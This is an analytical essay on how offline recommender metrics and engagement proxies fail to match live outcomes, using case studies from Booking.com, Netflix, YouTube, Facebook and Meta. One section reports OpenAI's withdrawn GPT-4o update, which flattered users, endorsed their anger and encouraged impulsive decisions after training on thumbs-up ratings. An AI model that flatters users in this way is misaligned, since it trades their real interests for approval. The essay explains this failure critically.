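The paper offers four reasons for the mismatch, which acolyer, in *150 successful machine learning models*, also summarises:

- **There may be little value left to gain.** After years of improvements, a better prediction may no longer change what people book.
- **The old and new models mostly agree.** Suppose the old model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the new one corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5 per cent of cases. In this example from Motohashi, the models disagree in only about 15 per cent of cases, so few users can reveal a difference.
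- **Very accurate predictions can unsettle people.** Booking.com saw signs of this with a model that recommended destinations.
- **The model may optimise a proxy too hard.** One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but the abundance of near-identical options made them less likely to book.

Only the similar hotels example is a clear case of a wrong target. When two models mostly agree, the new one may be a real improvement that the trial is too small to detect, so Booking.com compares models only on users for whom their outputs differ. The correlation alone is weak evidence that proxy objectives caused most of the mismatch, because it does not measure how much each reason contributed.

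### Clicks, viewing and sales

A live test can also produce two answers, depending on what it measures. TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster, suggests three titles on its streaming service when a film or the last available episode of a series ends. In May 2024, Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues compared two ways of choosing those titles (*Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*). The existing model used each viewer's long-term tastes. A new hybrid also used data on which titles people tended to watch straight after the one that had just ended.

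The offline score was the mean reciprocal rank, in which a model scores 1 if the title the person watched next is first on its list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 otherwise. The live figures come from ten days of data, and the last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Long-term tastes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 0.0049 | 0.2019 |
| Clicks per 1,000 displays | 17.3 | 16.5 |
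| Share of clicks that led to watching at least half | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Titles at least half watched, per 1,000 displays | 4.19 | 4.40 |

The hybrid's offline score was 41 times as high as the other model's, but it got about 5 per cent fewer clicks. People who clicked on its recommendations were about 10 per cent more likely to watch at least half of the title. TV 2 cares more about viewing than clicks, so by TV 2's standard the model with the higher offline score was the right choice.

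However, the advantage is smaller than the 10 per cent suggests. Per display, the hybrid led people to watch only 5 per cent more titles at least halfway. With around 100,000 displays a day on the service, a difference of this size could be due to chance. The long-term model may have attracted extra clicks from people who were only mildly interested.

Popularity helps explain the large offline gap. The 25 most popular titles accounted for more than half of all viewing time, and the hybrid recommended popular titles much more often than the long-term model did. Recommendations of popular titles often match what someone watched next, even if the person would have found those titles anyway.

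The offline and live tests may also have used different versions of the hybrid. Klimashevskaia and colleagues give the best weight on long-term tastes as 0.1 in one place and the chosen weight as 0.9 in another. Offline, the hybrid's recommendations were on average nearly five times as popular as the long-term model's, but in live use they were only 14 per cent more popular. A different weight could explain part of that drop, and part of the difference between the offline and live results.

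An experiment at OTTO, a German online shop, avoided this problem by using a single model with an adjustable setting. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained a neural network to predict both which product a shopper would click next and whether the shopper would order it. The setting determined how much each task counted. They gave five groups of users different settings for two weeks in 2024 and recorded about 26.5 million displays.

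Each setting had two offline scores. Recall was the share of clicked products that the model had placed in its top 20, and order density was the share of those correctly predicted clicks that ended in an order. A 1 per cent increase in recall went with a 0.9 per cent increase in the click rate but a 0.2 per cent decrease in the share of clicks that led to an order. Higher order density went with more orders per click, and the two scores multiplied together predicted the number of units sold.

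An offline score can therefore predict a live result well if it measures the same thing. Recall predicted clicks well, but higher recall came with fewer orders per click. The trade-off was still worthwhile for OTTO, because the additional clicks outweighed the lower order rate and the shop sold more units.

The five groups used versions of the same network, so the experiment doesn't show that recall can be used to compare networks of different designs. It does offer an easy way to check a metric. For a system with only one training objective, Wilm and Normann add an artificial second objective that pushes the model towards giving every product the same score. Giving that objective more weight makes the recommendations worse in a controlled way, so engineers can see which offline scores track the decline in live performance.

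### Where offline scores pick the winner

The most favourable evidence comes from product search at Amazon. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of rankers in live use. They merged both rankers' results into a single list for each shopper and measured which ranker's products sold more units. This method, called interleaving, needs far less traffic than an A/B test because each shopper sees results from both rankers.

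The researchers then checked whether offline scores picked the same winner. One of the best scores, NDCG, gives more credit for placing purchased products near the top. If a shopper bought a single product, its score is

NDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + position)

so a purchased product in first place earns 1 and one in third place earns 0.5. In the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference, this score picked the winner 97 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time. In the other 13 pairs, where the live result was less certain, it agreed with the apparent winner in nine.

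Amazon's test differs from Booking.com's in several ways that made its offline and live results more likely to agree. It measured agreement only on which ranker was better, whereas Booking.com's correlation also depends on the size of the difference. Both the offline labels and the live measure recorded purchases, so a ranker could not score well offline by favouring products that drew clicks but not sales. The researchers also replayed about two million real queries soon after shoppers had made them, which left little time for prices or tastes to change.

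One correction made the predictions worse. The team replaced each shopper's purchases with an estimated probability of purchase for the product, adjusted for its position on the page. Scores based on these labels picked the winner in only 66 to 78 per cent of the significant pairs. This may be because the probability averages over everyone who made the same query, and so discards information about what a particular shopper wanted.

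Airbnb uses offline scores to choose which ranking changes to test on live users. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports that adding 50 per cent more parameters to the ranker raises NDCG by only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. Engineers expect a gain of 0.3 per cent to bring a significant rise in bookings, and they run an A/B test to check.

How closely offline scores match live results also depends on the stage of the system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline scores were more closely linked to live revenue for the model that narrows down a pool of adverts than for the models that gather the pool. Several routes can supply adverts to the same pool, so improving one may barely change what users see. The paper concludes that a route's score is a reliable guide only if that route supplies much of the final result.

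### Shortcuts inside the benchmarks

Academic researchers rarely have access to live users, so they compare models on public datasets, which can contain shortcuts of their own. MovieLens, one of the most widely used, is a collection of film ratings from a website run by the GroupLens research group. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens: What Does It Mean?* (2023), Fan, Ji and colleagues examined how the site collects the ratings.

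New MovieLens users rate films from lists the site presents, often films they saw long ago, and the site's recommender influences which films come next. The order of their ratings therefore partly reflects the site's choices, not the order in which they watched the films. A model can predict the next rating well by learning how MovieLens chooses its lists, but this is useless on a streaming service, where people are deciding what to watch. Fan and colleagues found that models designed to use the order of events performed worse when the order of the ratings changed.

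A more general problem is leakage, in which training data include information that would not exist yet in live use. Researchers often test a model by hiding the last item in each user's history and training on everything else. Suppose Ana watched her last recorded film in March, and other users' histories continue until June. The model then predicts Ana's March choice after training on what other people watched in later months, and it may even recommend a film that came out in May.

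In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues found that all four models they tested recommended items not yet available at the time of the test. Changing the amount of leaked data also changed which model performed best, in ways that were hard to predict. Leakage can therefore affect a comparison even when every model has access to the same future data.

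Splitting the data by date removes this problem. TV 2's researchers trained on five months of viewing and tested on the following month, and OTTO's researchers also split their data by time. But the earlier recommender still influences the data, because it chose what people saw in both periods.

Language models bring another kind of leakage, because their training text may include the benchmark. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, prompted models from the GPT and Llama families to reproduce parts of MovieLens-1M, which has about a million film ratings. All the models had memorised some of it, and those that had memorised more tended to recommend films better. This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the better scores, since larger models may both memorise more and recommend better for other reasons. A fair test needs ratings that people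 gave after the model's training ended, because splitting an old dataset by date doesn't help if all of it was in the training text.

Even a clean public dataset may lack information that a live service needs. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) notes that such datasets often contain no prices or profits. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), Higley, Burke and colleagues report a similar problem with POPROX, a research platform that has emailed subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press articles since January 2025.

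Some published models represent each article by an ID number and learn from the clicks it receives. They can do well on a fixed dataset, but a daily newsletter consists of new articles that nobody has clicked. So the builders chose a model that uses headlines and trained it on MIND, a public news dataset. It worked well enough to start with, but it seemed to favour some topics, perhaps because MIND contains more articles on them.

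POPROX also lets subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics. The builders found no public dataset with such stated preferences and few offline metrics for how well recommendations match them, so they rely largely on reading the recommendations. Higley and colleagues did not compare offline scores with live results, but their experience shows that a model's benchmark rank may be irrelevant if the model cannot use the information a service has or do what its users ask.

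### Recent experiments at Netflix

Improvements to recommenders may still benefit users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released.

The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent, the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent, and the number of different titles they played by 1.2 per cent. Recommendations and plays also shifted from the most popular 5 per cent of titles towards those between the 50th and 95th percentiles, with little change for the least popular half.

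Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender recommends hits when it has too little evidence of what else a person would like. Better algorithms can identify a good match from less data. The most popular titles gain little because the system already finds their audience, and the least popular still have too few viewers for it to learn from. At Netflix, better predictions reduced the reliance on popularity even though none of the changes aimed to promote less popular titles.

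The experiment cannot show how often offline gains fail in live tests, because every change had already passed one. It also does not show how much happier people were. Users played 1.2 per cent more titles but gave only 0.57 per cent more positive ratings, so the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. The researchers suggest that people sampled titles they would not otherwise have tried, and that these suited them somewhat less well. People still found more titles they liked in total, which is better evidence of a benefit than viewing hours alone.

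In a companion study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix returned to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12 per cent if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random.

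These are predictions, since Netflix did not put the old algorithms back into use. To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment that randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed switching. This is good evidence for its estimates of small changes, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much larger change. Most of the researchers on both studies worked for Netflix.

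### What a log cannot record

Better benchmarks could close some of the gaps between offline and live results, but not all of them:

| What an offline score misses | Example | Could a better benchmark help? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in items that the earlier system did not show | A little-known film that would have suited a viewer | Yes, if the log includes some random displays |
| Slow responses | At Booking.com, about 30% more delay cost about 0.5% in conversion | Yes, by timing each model |
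| Stated preferences | A reader who wants no sports news | Yes, by recording them alongside clicks |
| Value to people who do not click | Newsletter readers who read only the headlines | Partly, by adding survey answers |
| The effect of a whole page | Similar hotels that make a decision harder | Partly, by recording full pages and final outcomes |
| Later changes in behaviour | Creators who copy whatever the new model rewards | No, because they happen only after launch |

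Offline tests that use random displays have the strongest evidence behind them. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) used a log from a news site that had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors. To evaluate a new model, engineers keep only the displays in which the random choice matches the article the model would have picked. The click rate on these displays is an unbiased estimate of the rate the model would get in live use. In the study, the estimates had a strong linear relationship with live click rates, and the method remained reliable for comparing models even when the site's business rules affected what people saw.

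This works best with a short list of candidates. If a site has 20 articles, a million random displays yield about 50,000 matches. With Netflix's roughly 7,000 US titles, they yield about 143, which would produce only about three clicks at a click rate of 2 per cent. Engineers can use more of the log by randomising only slightly and giving more weight to rare choices, so that a title with a 1 in 50 chance of being shown counts 50 times. But a few heavily weighted displays can then dominate the result and make it unreliable.

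Randomising recommendations also makes them worse while the company collects the data. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that giving entirely random recommendations to 1 per cent of Netflix users would cut total engagement by about 0.16 per cent. That is about three-quarters of the increase in viewing days that Netflix gained from two months of improvements. Netflix's lighter randomisation reduces engagement much less, but it provides less information about the titles its recommender would never have chosen.

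## Company records of changed objectives

Random displays help predict how well a model will do on a platform's chosen objective, but they can't show that the objective is wrong. YouTube and Facebook each concluded that their feeds were optimising the wrong objective, and changed it. Blog posts, leaked memos and court exhibits describe their reasons and what happened next. These records include details that outsiders cannot measure, such as the weights in a value formula and the results of unpublished tests. However, a company, a leaker or a lawyer chose which records to release, and whatever followed a change may have had another cause.

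### From clicks to watch time to surveys at YouTube

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views. In a post for video makers, YouTube (2012) conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, whether or not people kept watching, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, gave another example on YouTube's blog in 2021. Someone who wants to see a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose thumbnail suggests match footage, but it shows a fan talking in a bedroom. The next suggested video shows another fan, and so on until the viewer reaches the footage. When success is measured in views, this search scores higher than one that finds the match straight away.

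To fix this, YouTube began ranking suggestions by watch time in March 2012 and search results that October, when it summarized its experiments as "less clicking, more watching". The system credited a suggested video with the time people spent watching it and with the viewing that followed, so a short video could still rank highly if people went on to watch others.

Views on YouTube immediately fell by 20 per cent, while total watch time rose. If both figures describe the same change, the average view became at least 25 per cent longer (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), probably in part because fewer people were opening videos and abandoning them. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, but its posts include no separate measure of happiness. The average view would also have become longer if the new ranking had moved long videos up, as may have happened at Kuaishou.

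*YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in 2013 YouTube set a goal of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. The new problem was that people regretted some of their viewing. Goodrow wrote about staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such videos are moreish content, which lengthens a session without making it more worthwhile.

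Staff also noticed in 2015 that sensational tabloid content was appearing on home pages. Goodrow reports that demoting such content raised watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If so, the ranker had not been maximising watch time, its own proxy objective, perhaps because it learned from what people watched that day and not from whether they came back. However, Goodrow's baseline is "when we didn't place any limits", which could mean a control group or an earlier period. If it means an earlier period, ordinary growth could explain the whole increase.

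YouTube then began surveying viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". A viewer who spends 40 minutes on a two-star video and 5 minutes on a five-star one adds 45 minutes to total watchtime but only 5 to valued watchtime. Most people never answer the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and staff check its predictions against answers held back from training. This check covers only people who answer surveys, who may not be typical.

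Satisfaction also failed to match what YouTube wanted to recommend. Goodrow gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Their answers may be sincere, but YouTube does not want to recommend the videos. In 2019 it began using a model trained on human evaluators' judgements to demote "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules. In the United States, watch time on such videos from recommendations, excluding channels people subscribed to, fell by 70 per cent. That figure is weaker evidence of a decline if YouTube used the same model to demote the videos and to count them, because any video the model missed would have been neither demoted nor counted.

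None of these proxies fully replaced the one before. Tubefilter (2021) quoted Goodrow as ranking satisfaction first "after responsibility", and Search Engine Journal reported that click rates and watch time were still important in 2025. YouTube does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the surveys matter.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in memos leaked to the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Both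 motives may have been genuine, but they need different tests, because a rise in comments would meet the aim of restoring engagement without being much evidence that well-being had improved.

Facebook measured its new proxy, meaningful social interactions (MSI), in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a post with 20 likes and 10 substantial comments would earn 320, whether the comments were friendly or insulting.

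The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Few other cases include both a proxy and a separate measure of the intended objective that moved in opposite directions over the same months. However, Hagey and Horwitz don't give percentages or report whether users who still had the old ranking were any happier.

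The points for comments and reshares caused the trouble described in the memos. Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Favouring friends seems to have helped, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals were not. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. At 30 points each, those comments would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to criticise the formula, but Facebook's data scientists took up the complaint in their own memo.

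Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had, by its own estimate, increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own conduct, but the complaints came from several countries and agreed with what the data scientists had found in the posts.

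Another figure in the same article is much weaker evidence. Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. That period followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017 and began before the ranking change, so we can't tell from the figure whether the ranking or the politics caused the rise.

### Cutting the weights

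In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used leaked documents to trace how Facebook treated emoji reactions. Facebook counted every reaction, including the angry face, as a sign that the user wanted more of the same. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry face to show dislike, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often. X's formula, by contrast, subtracts points for predicted signs of dislike.

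In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A proposal to lower the value of several reactions began to circulate that July, but Facebook dropped it at the last minute, and the weights stayed where they were until 2020. These are the values, with a like worth 1:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | From September 2020 |
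|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love, sad | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and that their activity was unaffected. This is a rare record of a fix to a deployed system that improved the separate measures without lowering the proxy. Merrill and Oremus do not give effect sizes or describe the comparison behind them. Facebook also adjusted other signals in the same round, so the angry-face change may not account for all of the improvement. For instance, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people posted to push items up the feed.

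It is not very surprising that activity held up. According to a 2020 document, users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions contributed about 3 per cent as many points as likes. They probably mattered much more on political and health posts, where they were concentrated, but the 30 points for a comment must have affected the feed as a whole more.

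Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Post of misinforming its readers and rewrote the article's opening to describe engineers deciding how to weight a new kind of signal. The criticism is partly fair. The headline mentioned "five points for anger", but the engineers gave every emoji the same five points, and love reactions outnumbered angry ones by about 26 to 1. However, the criticism doesn't address the fact that Facebook kept the weight for more than a year after its own staff had linked it to bad content.

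Another fault was in the scale of the scores. Facebook demoted a suspect post by, for example, halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after its score was halved, a post with a billion points would stay at the top of the feed. The scores had the kind of heavy tail that theory treats as most dangerous, and demotion may have failed to move the posts that most needed it.

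The largest available correction concerned "downstream MSI", the staff's name for a term that raised a post's ranking if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further. In her memo about the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Rewarding MSI less would probably reduce it, so this condition ruled out any correction large enough to cause a material fall.

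Facebook did not dispute the weights. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that partisan division had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company had a team to deal with it. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits, which is close to what the data scientists had been writing since 2018.

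### Exhibits from the trials of 2026

In 2026, lawsuits over harm to young users made many more internal company documents public. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube had designed their platforms to addict young users, and awarded one woman $6 million (Desmarais, Euronews, 2026). A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

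Shown documents about the billion-hour goal at that trial, Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). That may fairly describe a system that now uses surveys and demotions, but it does not fit 2012, when the company told creators that it favoured videos which increased the time people spent on YouTube. Zuckerberg also denied trying to maximise time spent, although plaintiffs produced internal "milestones" for raising average use above 40 minutes a day (Quartz). The milestones show that managers wanted more use, but not which quantity the ranker optimised.

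New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) provides more direct evidence about ranking. The judge quoted a Meta research presentation from June 2023 which stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" and that teenagers had worse experiences than adults with harmful content and contact. He also relied on internal tests from June 2019, in which Instagram recommended more minors' accounts to users who already followed minors. Teenagers made up 26 per cent of the accounts it recommended to people Meta classed as groomers. The fault lay in the system's objective, since it had correctly predicted whom these adults would engage with.

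The judge also found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but the judge considered their approach too restrictive. Much of the evidence against Meta concerned social media use in general, or features such as notifications and "like" counts. The ruling is therefore better evidence of what Meta optimised for than of how much harm the ranking objective caused.

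New Mexico also asked the court to change Meta's algorithms, but the judge refused. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and said that granting them would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for what users post. Instead he ordered Meta, among other things, to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. The order caps the proxy, time spent, but Meta can still optimize its ranking for the same target within those hours.

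In a federal trial in Oakland that August, states produced a 2016 email that described Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent" (The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*). Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial, so the email has had less scrutiny than the New Mexico exhibits, which a judge weighed against Meta's evidence.

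Many readers will meet exhibits only through the people campaigning on them. Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026), an advocacy group's digest, quotes dozens of lines from the federal litigation. One of the most useful comes from a 2019 strategy paper in which YouTube staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". That is a plain statement of a gap between a proxy and an intended objective, though it is an opinion and not a measurement. Elsewhere the group's reading goes well beyond the wording:

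| Exhibit | The group's reading | What the wording supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper: 32 million users aged 13 to 24 habitually watch over two hours a day; teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems | YouTube trapped millions of minors, and late viewers were more likely to develop problems | The age band includes adults, and troubled teenagers may simply stay up later |
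| 2021 plan: help with falling asleep "just wasn't as high a ROI" as other projects | Protecting children's sleep was not profitable enough | Staff preferred other projects, probably also well-being features, since this was the well-being team's plan |
| 2012 notes: "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction" | Addiction was YouTube's stated goal | Somebody wrote this while reviewing an app for video makers |

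The digest also joins a January 2021 comment to a sentence from an August 2024 paper and prints them as a single quotation. Each half may be accurate, but no employee wrote the combined statement. Plaintiffs and campaigners have no reason to publish memos in which managers agreed with staff who worried about well-being, so the number of damning lines is a poor guide to how the companies usually decided.

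### Creators learn what the ranking rewards

By September 2012, six months after YouTube first changed its suggestions, some creators were already changing their videos based on different guesses about the formula. Some made shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that their tactic might backfire.

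Creators can adapt to a formula without knowing it, by posting different things, seeing which ones spread, and making more of those. The Polish party presumably never saw Facebook's points, but it still found that negative posts did better. A fixed test set can't show this adaptation, and an A/B test can miss most of it.

Suppose that half of all party posts are negative and that a neutral ranking displays them in that proportion. A new ranking gives each negative post 1.5 times the exposure of a positive one. The parties then respond as the Polish one did, and 80 per cent of their posts become negative. The exposure figure is invented. These are the shares of displayed posts that are negative:

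| | Neutral ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the parties adapt | 50% | 60% |
| After they adapt | 80% | 86% |

A test on old posts would measure an effect of 10 percentage points from the new ranking. An A/B test run after the parties had adapted would measure only 6, because both groups of users see posts by the same authors, who write for the ranking that most people have. The true change is 36 points, from 50 to 86 per cent. Returning to the neutral ranking would lower the share only to 80 per cent until the parties changed their habits again. To measure the whole effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for an entire country or language, so that authors there faced only one version.

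Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a similar argument about research on persuasion. Experiments that change some people's feeds for a few months have had mixed results. Clementson argues that these results are compatible with serious harm, because people also learn from ranking what to post, which changes what everyone can see. The Facebook memos support the claim that ranking changes what people post. It is harder to establish whether the changed supply did serious harm, because it reached everyone and left no comparison group.

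### A chat model that flattered its users

Developers of chat models also train on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model had become sycophantic, meaning that it had learned to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed the company's tests.

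OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals are weighted, as in a feed's value formula. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

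Changes that each pass when tested alone can fail when combined. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, and each of two new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 if both are added, and training then pushes the model towards it.

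Before release, the model's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the model. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new model had also been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so good ratings were little evidence that its answers helped people. The testers' unease was the only evidence based on a different kind of judgement, and it was the hardest to quantify.

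The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a change of target, much like YouTube's move from watch time to surveys. In its fuller account, OpenAI added changes to testing: sycophancy evaluations before each release, an opt-in trial phase for users, and a commitment to block a launch over behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

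Restoring the old version removed the whole update, so it could not show which part had made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI says only that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made it worse in some cases. Its account doesn't describe a test of the ratings alone, which would have required retraining the model without those ratings, keeping everything else the same, and measuring sycophancy in both versions.

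## Surveys and long-running experiments inside platforms

The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI trained on came only from users who chose to press a button. A platform can get a more representative measure by asking users about a random sample of the items they viewed. It can also run an experiment for months to see who keeps coming back. Large platforms do both, and many of them train their rankers on the survey answers.

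*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop for researchers and staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts or videos. Several had found that predicted survey answers correlated with whether people kept using the platform, but the group knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta has since published two live tests.

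### Meta's interest survey for Reels

Reels are short videos that Facebook recommends, often from creators the viewer doesn't follow. In January 2026 Meta described how it had added a survey to Reels ranking. It asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Thousands of people answer each day, on a scale from 1 to 5.

People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them, so Meta weights the answers. Suppose the question goes to 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones, with these invented results:

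| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 100 | 20 |
| Said the video matched | 70 | 8 |

A plain count gives 78 matches in 120 answers, or 65 per cent. But each frequent user who answered represents 10 people, and each occasional user represents 50, so the weighted estimate is (700 + 400) / 2,000, or 55 per cent. Weighting corrects only for differences the platform has recorded. If the few occasional users who answered were unusually pleased, 55 per cent is still too high.

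Meta then trains a small model to predict whether a person would rate a video highly. Its inputs are the main ranking model's predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to like or share the video, plus some features of the user and the content. Because the main model has already learned from a vast number of views, the small one only has to learn how predicted behaviour relates to stated interest, which takes relatively few survey answers. The drawback is that the small model can distinguish between two videos with the same predicted behaviour only by using the extra features.

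The value formula includes the predicted rating, so a high rating modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to find candidate videos.

Before the survey, Meta had guessed people's interests using simple rules. It checked both methods against survey answers:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all guesses that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
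| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that the method found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 per cent of the rated videos were real matches. In 1,000 ratings, the earlier rules would have predicted about 369 matches, about 178 of them correctly. The new model would have predicted about 411, about 260 of them correctly. Always guessing "no match" would have been right 61 per cent of the time, more often than the earlier rules. That makes the rules a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much the survey adds to a ranker that already predicts likes and viewing time.

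The 48.3 per cent figure describes those rules, not Facebook's whole recommender. Social Media Today reported it as the "alignment" of Meta's recommendation systems with users' true interests, and said this had since risen to more than 70 per cent. The article seems to have compared the precision of the old rules with the accuracy of the new model. Neither figure is the share of recommended videos that interest people.

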